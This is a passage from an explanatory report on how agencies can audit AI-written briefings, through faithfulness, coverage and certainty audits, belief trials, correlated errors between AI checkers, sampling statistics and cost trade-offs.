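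Perplexity also treated a lack of coverage as a denial. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it found nothing about it on a Georgian broadcaster's website and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. A faithfulness audit would describe this as treating "not addressed" as "contradicted". The same mistake in an intelligence briefing could turn "we have no report of an order" into "the army has not given an order".

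The study has no human baseline, because the journalists did not grade other journalists' articles in the same way. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, since AI assistants compete with them for readers. However, most of the examples they published are specific enough to check, and the results showed some improvement. In the BBC's part of the study, 37 percent of answers had significant problems, down from 51 percent in its first test a few months earlier.

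The 2025 study was the second round of this research, after the BBC's. The organizers wanted to continue it on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. But the EBU was still citing the October 2025 figures the following summer (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), so a third round had probably not appeared by then.

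### When human checkers disagree

Researchers judge AI checkers by comparing them with people, but people don't always agree with each other. Min and colleagues had two annotators label a tenth of the biographies. The two gave the same label to 96 percent of InstructGPT's claims, 90 percent of ChatGPT's and 88 percent of Perplexity's. At 90 percent agreement, two annotators would disagree about four claims in a briefing of 40, twice as many as the two unsupported claims in the earlier example.

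Simple percentages also make agreement look better than it is, because they include agreement by chance. Most of Perplexity's claims were supported, so two people assigning labels at random, but in the right proportions, would have agreed on about 55 percent of them. The annotators agreed on 88 percent, which is well above chance but still leaves real doubt about the labels.

The researchers then re-examined 30 of Perplexity's claims that annotators had marked as unsupported. Three of the labels were mistakes, typically because the annotator had checked the person's own Wikipedia page and the information was on another one. Five claims were subjective, often because Perplexity had repeated someone's opinion as fact. Some of an AI checker's apparent errors may therefore be mistakes in the human labels. An agency could use two labelers for the most important claims, as ODNI does when it grades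 whole products.

### False sources and misleading combinations

An audit cannot detect false sources. A summary that accurately repeated Curveball's claims would have scored 100 percent.

True claims can also mislead in combination. Suppose a briefing says, "The army put up forty tents near the crossing on Monday. Customs officers closed two lanes on Tuesday." The sources may support both sentences, but many readers will assume that the officers closed the lanes because of the army. If a source explains that a road crew had booked the closure months earlier, those readers have drawn a false conclusion from two accurate statements. *SoK* treats this as a limit of formal checking methods, because a claim can follow logically from the evidence and still lead people to infer more than the evidence shows. Splitting the text into separate claims makes the problem harder to see, because the false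 idea lies in the connection between them.

One remedy is to add the likely inference, in this case "Customs officers closed the lanes because of the army", to the list and check it like any other claim. The auditor must first use judgment to identify the inference.

Automated checking is more promising for numerical claims. *SoK* describes a system called VeriFin that compares financial claims with companies' filings and uses a logic program to test the arithmetic. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92. Similar software could check the totals, dates and percentages in a briefing, and people could check the rest.

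### Errors shared by writer and checker

If one model writes a briefing and a similar model checks it, the checker may misread the same passages as the writer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured this overlap by having pairs of models, drawn from 15 models in five families, judge the same claims. The correlation between their errors was 0.25, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. Both models gave the same wrong verdict on 13.3 percent of false claims. Reading the verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer was more accurate and reduced this share to 9.1 percent, but the remaining errors overlapped at least as much.

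Even a correlation of 0.25 can matter a great deal. If the writer and the checker each misread one passage in ten and their errors were unrelated, the checker would misread 10 percent of the passages that the writer got wrong. With a correlation of 0.25, it would misread 32.5 percent of them (0.10 + 0.25 × 0.90). The real overlap could be larger. The models in the experiment judged fixed claims, and the researchers expect that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's text.

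Adding more checkers helps less when they tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among the errors of ten AI judges. A standard formula divides the number of judges by 1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation, so these ten were worth 10 ÷ 2.89, or about 3.5, independent judges. With the same correlation, a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five independent judges.

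A second checker can still be worthwhile. In the example with 40 claims, one checker misses at least one of the two bad claims 36 percent of the time. Adding a second checker of the same quality would cut this to 8 percent if the two checkers' misses were unrelated, and to 15 percent if their misses had a correlation of 0.25. It would also produce more false alarms.

Choosing a different developer's model should reduce the overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. But it also found more similar errors between more accurate models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as their abilities improve. An agency that picks the two best models may therefore get two that make similar mistakes.

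Even a different type of AI may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized judging systems called decision models. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when they spent more effort on each judgment. The researchers could not determine why. Some of these shared errors may come from mistakes in the human ratings used to score them, since two AI judges that disagree with a mistaken rating will both be marked wrong.

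Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to measure how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. For briefings, the best examples would be real mistakes by the writing model that people found by reading the sources. A checker may catch errors that staff invent for a test and still miss the ones it would have made itself.

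## Checking for missing material and changed beliefs

A faithfulness audit starts from the statements in a summary, so it cannot find what the summary leaves out. It also does not measure what readers believe afterwards. An agency can find omissions with a coverage audit, which starts from the key facts in the sources and checks whether the summary includes them. A certainty audit compares how firmly the sources and the summary state each judgment, and a belief trial compares the beliefs of people who read the summary with those of people who read the sources.

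### Coverage audits

A coverage audit has four steps:

1. At least two readers receive the decision-maker's question and the whole collection of documents, but not the summary.
2. Each reader lists the key facts and marks whether they support the main claim or count against it.
3. Another person checks which of the listed facts appear in the summary.
4. That person divides the number of facts found by the number listed, separately for supporting and contrary facts.

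If the readers saw only the passages the search returned, they could not notice a document it missed. They should write their lists before seeing the summary, because Wang and colleagues found that what people read first can anchor their judgment.

*FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) defines a summary's completeness as the share of key facts it includes. A key fact is a short sentence that conveys one piece of information and names at most two or three people or things. A single completeness score can hide bias. Suppose the key facts about Karsk are the five independent reports from the earlier example, three that support a closure and two that count against it.

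| Summary contains | All facts | Supporting facts | Contrary facts | Reader's estimate of a closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three supporting reports | 60% | 100% | 0% | 73% |
| Two supporting, one contrary | 60% | 67% | 50% | 31% |
| One supporting, one contrary | 40% | 33% | 50% | 18% |
| All five reports | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |

Two of the summaries score 60 percent overall, but only the one-sided summary would lead the governor to order emergency fuel. The summary with just two reports scores lowest, yet its reader's estimate ends up close to the 23 percent that the full record supports.

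### Who decides what is key

*QAPyramid* (2024) explains that researchers introduced the Pyramid method in 2004 to make evaluations of summaries more reproducible, because people differ about what is important. Experts using the method extract the key facts from several summaries written by people.

But people's summaries have gaps too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In one of the two sets of notes, 56 percent of the discrepancies were missing facts. The standard was strict, since a short note can reasonably leave things out, but the result is a good reason to write the list from the sources.

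An agency can also give its readers a template of the kinds of facts to look for. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sets out categories of key facts for six kinds of text. The categories for news and interviews include counterarguments, but those for government reports do not. An intelligence agency would need to add categories for contrary evidence, dissent and the limits of the sources.

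Given a list of key facts, people largely agree on which ones a summary contains. Annotators in the same study scored 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, though they saw an AI model's verdict on each fact, which may have raised the score. The best models of the time kept only 50 to 55 percent of the key facts in English texts, although 86 to 89 percent of the sentences in their summaries were faithful to the source.

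People agree much less on which facts are key. For *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025), 18 experts rated how important it was for a summary to answer certain questions, such as what treatment a medical trial had tested. The average correlation between two experts' ratings was 0.60 for meetings and 0.46 for medical trials, but only 0.16 for discussions of astrophysics. The researchers suspect that meetings and trials have firmer conventions about what a summary should contain. ICD 203 might provide such conventions for intelligence.

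The experiment also compared what the models kept in their summaries with the experts' ratings of importance, and the two correlated only weakly, at 0.24 on average. The models' own ratings of importance poorly predicted what they kept, so asking a model whether it included everything important is not a reliable check.

In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), a model drafted the list of key facts and people settled the doubtful cases, with an agreement of 0.60. This saves work, but people who start from a model's list may miss facts the model left out.

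Written rules help people and models grade how serious an omission is. Fox and colleagues found that agreement between two AI graders rose from 0.18 to 0.66 with a written rubric, though the second test used a different pair of models and different facts. In *IatroBench* (2026), two physicians grading the harm from omissions gave the same grade 69 percent of the time and were within one grade 98 percent of the time. An agency could report one coverage score for facts on both readers' lists and another for facts on either list, to show officials how much the result depends on the readers.

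### Using AI to find omissions

AI checkers are much worse at noticing missing facts than false ones. Fox and colleagues gave eight versions of an AI judge pairs of medical notes, one sound and one with a single flaw. The judges ranked the sound note higher in 79 to 94 percent of pairs when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but in only 50 to 63 percent when it was an omission. Ties counted as half, and guessing would give 50 percent. The researchers think this is because an omission leaves no text for the judge to point to.

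Asking the judge to look for omissions, or asking it eight times, did not make it useful on single notes. A version of the coverage audit did help. The AI first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked each one against the note. One method of this kind caught 25 percent of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the sound ones. Another caught 37 percent and wrongly flagged 6 percent, so even the better one missed almost two thirds. Doctors in an earlier study that the paper cites caught only about a quarter to a third of omissions, but they did no better with other errors.

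In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences in a patient's record a clinician would include in a summary. Their tool lists the most important sentences that an AI summary leaves out. It takes under 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents per summary. Two clinicians reviewed ten suggested omissions for each of 25 summaries and agreed on 72 percent of them. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 serious omissions per summary, and both confirmed 2.8.

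The test does not show how many omissions the tool missed. To find out, clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences for each stay. Such a tool also learns the habits of the people who wrote the old summaries. If an agency trained a tool on estimates like the one about Iraq, the tool might learn that a caveat about smallpox does not belong in the key judgments.

Another method, described in *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026), replaces one fact in the source, keeps the summary fixed, and measures how far the summary's probability under a language model falls. If the Karsk report said "several artillery pieces" instead of "no artillery", the probability of a summary that mentions the lack of artillery should fall sharply, while the probability of one that leaves artillery out should hardly change. *COVERAGE-TRACE* presents this as a promising approach rather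 than a finished tool.

### Certainty audits

A certainty audit pairs each judgment in the summary with the source passages behind it. The auditor then records what happened to the likelihood, the analytic confidence, any dissent and the source description. Suppose analysts write this about Karsk:

> There is a roughly even chance that the army will close the crossing this week. We have low confidence in this judgment because we have no source on the army's plans. Analysts at the border service consider a closure unlikely. Most of our information comes from one truck driver.

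The summary reads: "Several reports indicate that the army will probably close the crossing this week, although some analysts disagree."

| | Source | Summary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Roughly even chance (45–55%) | "Probably" (55–80%) | Raised |
| Analytic confidence | Low, with a reason | Nothing | Dropped |
| Dissent | The border service considers a closure unlikely | "Some analysts disagree" | Lowered |
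| Source description | Mostly one truck driver | "Several reports" | Raised |

All four changes make a closure seem more certain. Dropping "high confidence" would make it seem less certain, so the auditor should note what the summary dropped. The auditor should also be careful about the direction of a change, because changing "unlikely" to "very unlikely" lowers the stated likelihood of a closure but makes the writer sound more certain.

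Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, ran an audit of this kind on 1,200 medical documents containing 9,184 phrases such as "possible pneumonia". Three models summarized the documents or rewrote them for patients. Without special instructions, they kept the original level of certainty for only 34 to 46 percent of the conditions they mentioned. They dropped the qualifying words and stated the condition as definite in 38 to 45 percent of cases, and made the condition sound less certain in about 2 percent or fewer. Telling the models to preserve doubt raised the best rate of keeping the original certainty to 63 percent.

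These figures measure more than lost doubt. About a third of the phrases were firm denials such as "no evidence of pneumonia", and a model that drops "no" reverses the meaning instead of adding certainty. The software that extracted the phrases was also about 82 percent accurate. The models left out 45 to 67 percent of the conditions, so an audit of only the judgments that remained would miss much of the lost doubt.

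AI could still do some of the checking. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly how certain a phrase was, it chose the correct level from five options 78 percent of the time. It did worst on "possible". *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) offers six questions for AI checkers, such as whether a summary omits words like "may" or presents one source's claim as a broad consensus. An agency would have to add a question about whether the summary keeps likelihood separate from analytic confidence.

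The auditor should look for passages that qualify a judgment as well as the one that best supports it. Research on factual accuracy mostly tests whether some retrieved source supports a claim, according to *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026). The claim that Iraq's tubes were for centrifuges would pass that test. The paper instead groups evidence by features such as strength and certainty, so that a checker weighs supporting and qualifying passages together.

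### Belief trials

A summary can pass both audits and still mislead if readers draw a false conclusion from true statements. A belief trial tests for this directly. The agency randomly gives readers either the sources or the summary, asks them all to estimate a probability, such as the chance that the army will close the crossing this week, and compares the two groups' average estimates. Xu and colleagues similarly randomized readers, but did not compare the summaries with full sources.

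The number of readers depends on how much their answers vary and how small a gap the agency wants to detect:

Readers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ gap)²

The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap of the chosen size (80 percent power). If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a gap of 10 points takes 98 readers per group. A gap of 20 points takes 25, and a gap of 5 points takes 392.

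Even with 100 readers per group, the 95 percent margin of error is about 7 points. If the groups' averages are equal, the summary could still be shifting beliefs by up to that much in either direction.

Few agencies can spare 200 people for one briefing, so belief trials are better suited to testing a tool before an agency adopts it. A trial would need fewer people if each person read the sources for some briefings and the summary for others. The agency should report the gap for each briefing as well as the average. If one summary raises readers' estimates by 15 points and another lowers them by 15, the average gap is zero even though both misled their readers.

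### When the full-source readers are wrong

People who read the sources can also make mistakes. In *Is Summary Useful or Not?* (2023), people with summaries finished all three tasks faster. They were worse at answering questions about the text but better at classifying texts and judging how similar they were. Long sources may contain details that distract readers from the main point.

The sources can be misleading. Someone who read the reports on Iraq's weapons might have been nearly certain that the weapons existed. A summary that left its readers less certain would have failed a belief trial, even though their beliefs were closer to the truth. The trial shows whether a summary leaves readers with different beliefs than the sources would, so the agency has to test separately whether those beliefs are accurate.

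An evaluator can compare the accuracy of people who read the sources with that of people who read only a summary by using past cases with known outcomes, as long as the readers do not recognize them. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose source readers put the chance that a crossing will close at 80 percent, summary readers put it at 60 percent, and the crossing stays open. Their scores are 0.64 and 0.36. Lower scores are better, so the summary readers did better even though the summary had shifted their estimate by 20 points.

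One case proves little, because an event with an 80 percent chance still fails to happen one time in five. The agency would need dozens of cases, or invented cases with a known answer. Bayes' rule gives 23 percent for the five Karsk reports, and the agency can compare both groups' estimates with that figure. If both groups are wrong in the same direction, a better summary will not help, and analysts should re-examine the sources and the alternatives.

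### What a sample can promise

An agency that produces thousands of briefings can check a random sample of their statements. Suppose people check 300 statements and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The agency can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is at most about 1 percent.

Even at an error rate of 1 percent, a briefing with 30 statements has a 26 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of containing at least one error. To be equally confident that this chance is below 5 percent, the agency would have to check about 1,750 statements without finding an error.

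The calculation assumes that the checkers catch every error. If they catch only 80 percent, a clean sample of 300 is compatible with an error rate of about 1.25 percent, and the risk for a 30-statement briefing rises to 31 percent. The statements should also come from many briefings. One outdated document can cause several errors in the same briefing, so checking 300 statements from ten briefings provides less information than checking one statement from each of 300 briefings.

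Sampling can also reduce the work of coverage audits. *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation* (2019) describes a method that checks a random sample of key facts. Its scores matched those of the full Pyramid method better than simple overall ratings did. But a sample can easily miss contrary facts when there are few of them. If two of 20 key facts are contrary and the auditor checks five at random, the sample has a 55 percent chance of missing both. The auditor should therefore check every contrary fact and sample only the supporting ones.

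Checking a sample of briefings cannot show that a particular unchecked one is correct. So before sending people to board a ship, a commander needs someone to check the report about that ship.

### A routine scaled to the stakes

*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of research, distinguishes drafting a report from producing verified intelligence. Verified intelligence has traceable claims and calibrated confidence levels, shows where sources disagree, and has been checked by an analyst. No paper in the review shows an AI system fully meeting that standard. An agency could work toward it by choosing checks based on how readers will use a briefing.

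| Situation | Checks |
|---|---|
| Background reading | Software checks every statement; people check a random sample each month |
| Advice on a decision | Also a certainty audit of each main judgment and a coverage audit with one independent reader |
| Action that is hard to reverse | People check every statement against the original documents; two independent readers for the coverage audit |
| Adoption of a new tool or model | A belief trial and a sample of at least 300 statements |

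A coverage audit with one reader is weaker than the full version but will still catch many one-sided summaries. A new model needs a new sample because the old model's results may not apply to it.

The agency should also log the prompt, the model version, the search, the passages it returned and the drafts. An auditor who finds an important report missing from a briefing can then tell whether the search missed it or the model left it out.

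### Cost and time saved

Audits can use up the time that AI saves. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians took a median of 7 minutes and 8 seconds to read and take in a simulated patient record, while GPT-4 summarized one in 16 seconds, so a seven-minute audit would cancel the saving.

Some tools save little time even when no one formally audits their summaries. Physicians in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* were not significantly faster with AI summaries, although 87.5 percent said the tool would improve speed. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, a pilot study of breast cancer patients' records, found that clinicians had to correct errors in 40 percent of cases and considered 45 percent not thorough enough. It did not clearly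 show that the tool reduced mental effort.

The savings are greater when there is far more material than anyone could read. Greenberg reports that the British government's tool Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses about water regulation into themes in about two hours, at a cost of £240, and that experts spent 22 hours checking the results. That is less than two seconds per response, so the experts cannot have reread them all. The tool agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83 percent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 percent of the time. The higher figure does not show that the tool is better than the experts, because it counts a match with either group.

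Suppose an analyst needs three hours to read the sources for a briefing and two to write it. An AI tool saves nearly all of that time. A coverage audit with one reader takes three hours and the other checks take one, which leaves a saving of about an hour. With two readers, the checks take seven hours in total, longer than writing the briefing by hand. But people also omit and exaggerate, so a human-written briefing for the same decision needs the same checks, which brings the total to 12 hours for the human version and about seven for the AI version.

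An agency that cannot afford an audit can at least tell readers to treat the summary as a starting point, as *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* advises physicians to do when time is short. But for important decisions, an audit costs little compared with a mistake. Seven hours of checking at $100 an hour costs $700. The one-sided summary about Karsk would lead the governor to place a fuel order that loses about $1.9 million on average. Audits would therefore pay for themselves if they prevented one such mistake in 2,600 briefings.
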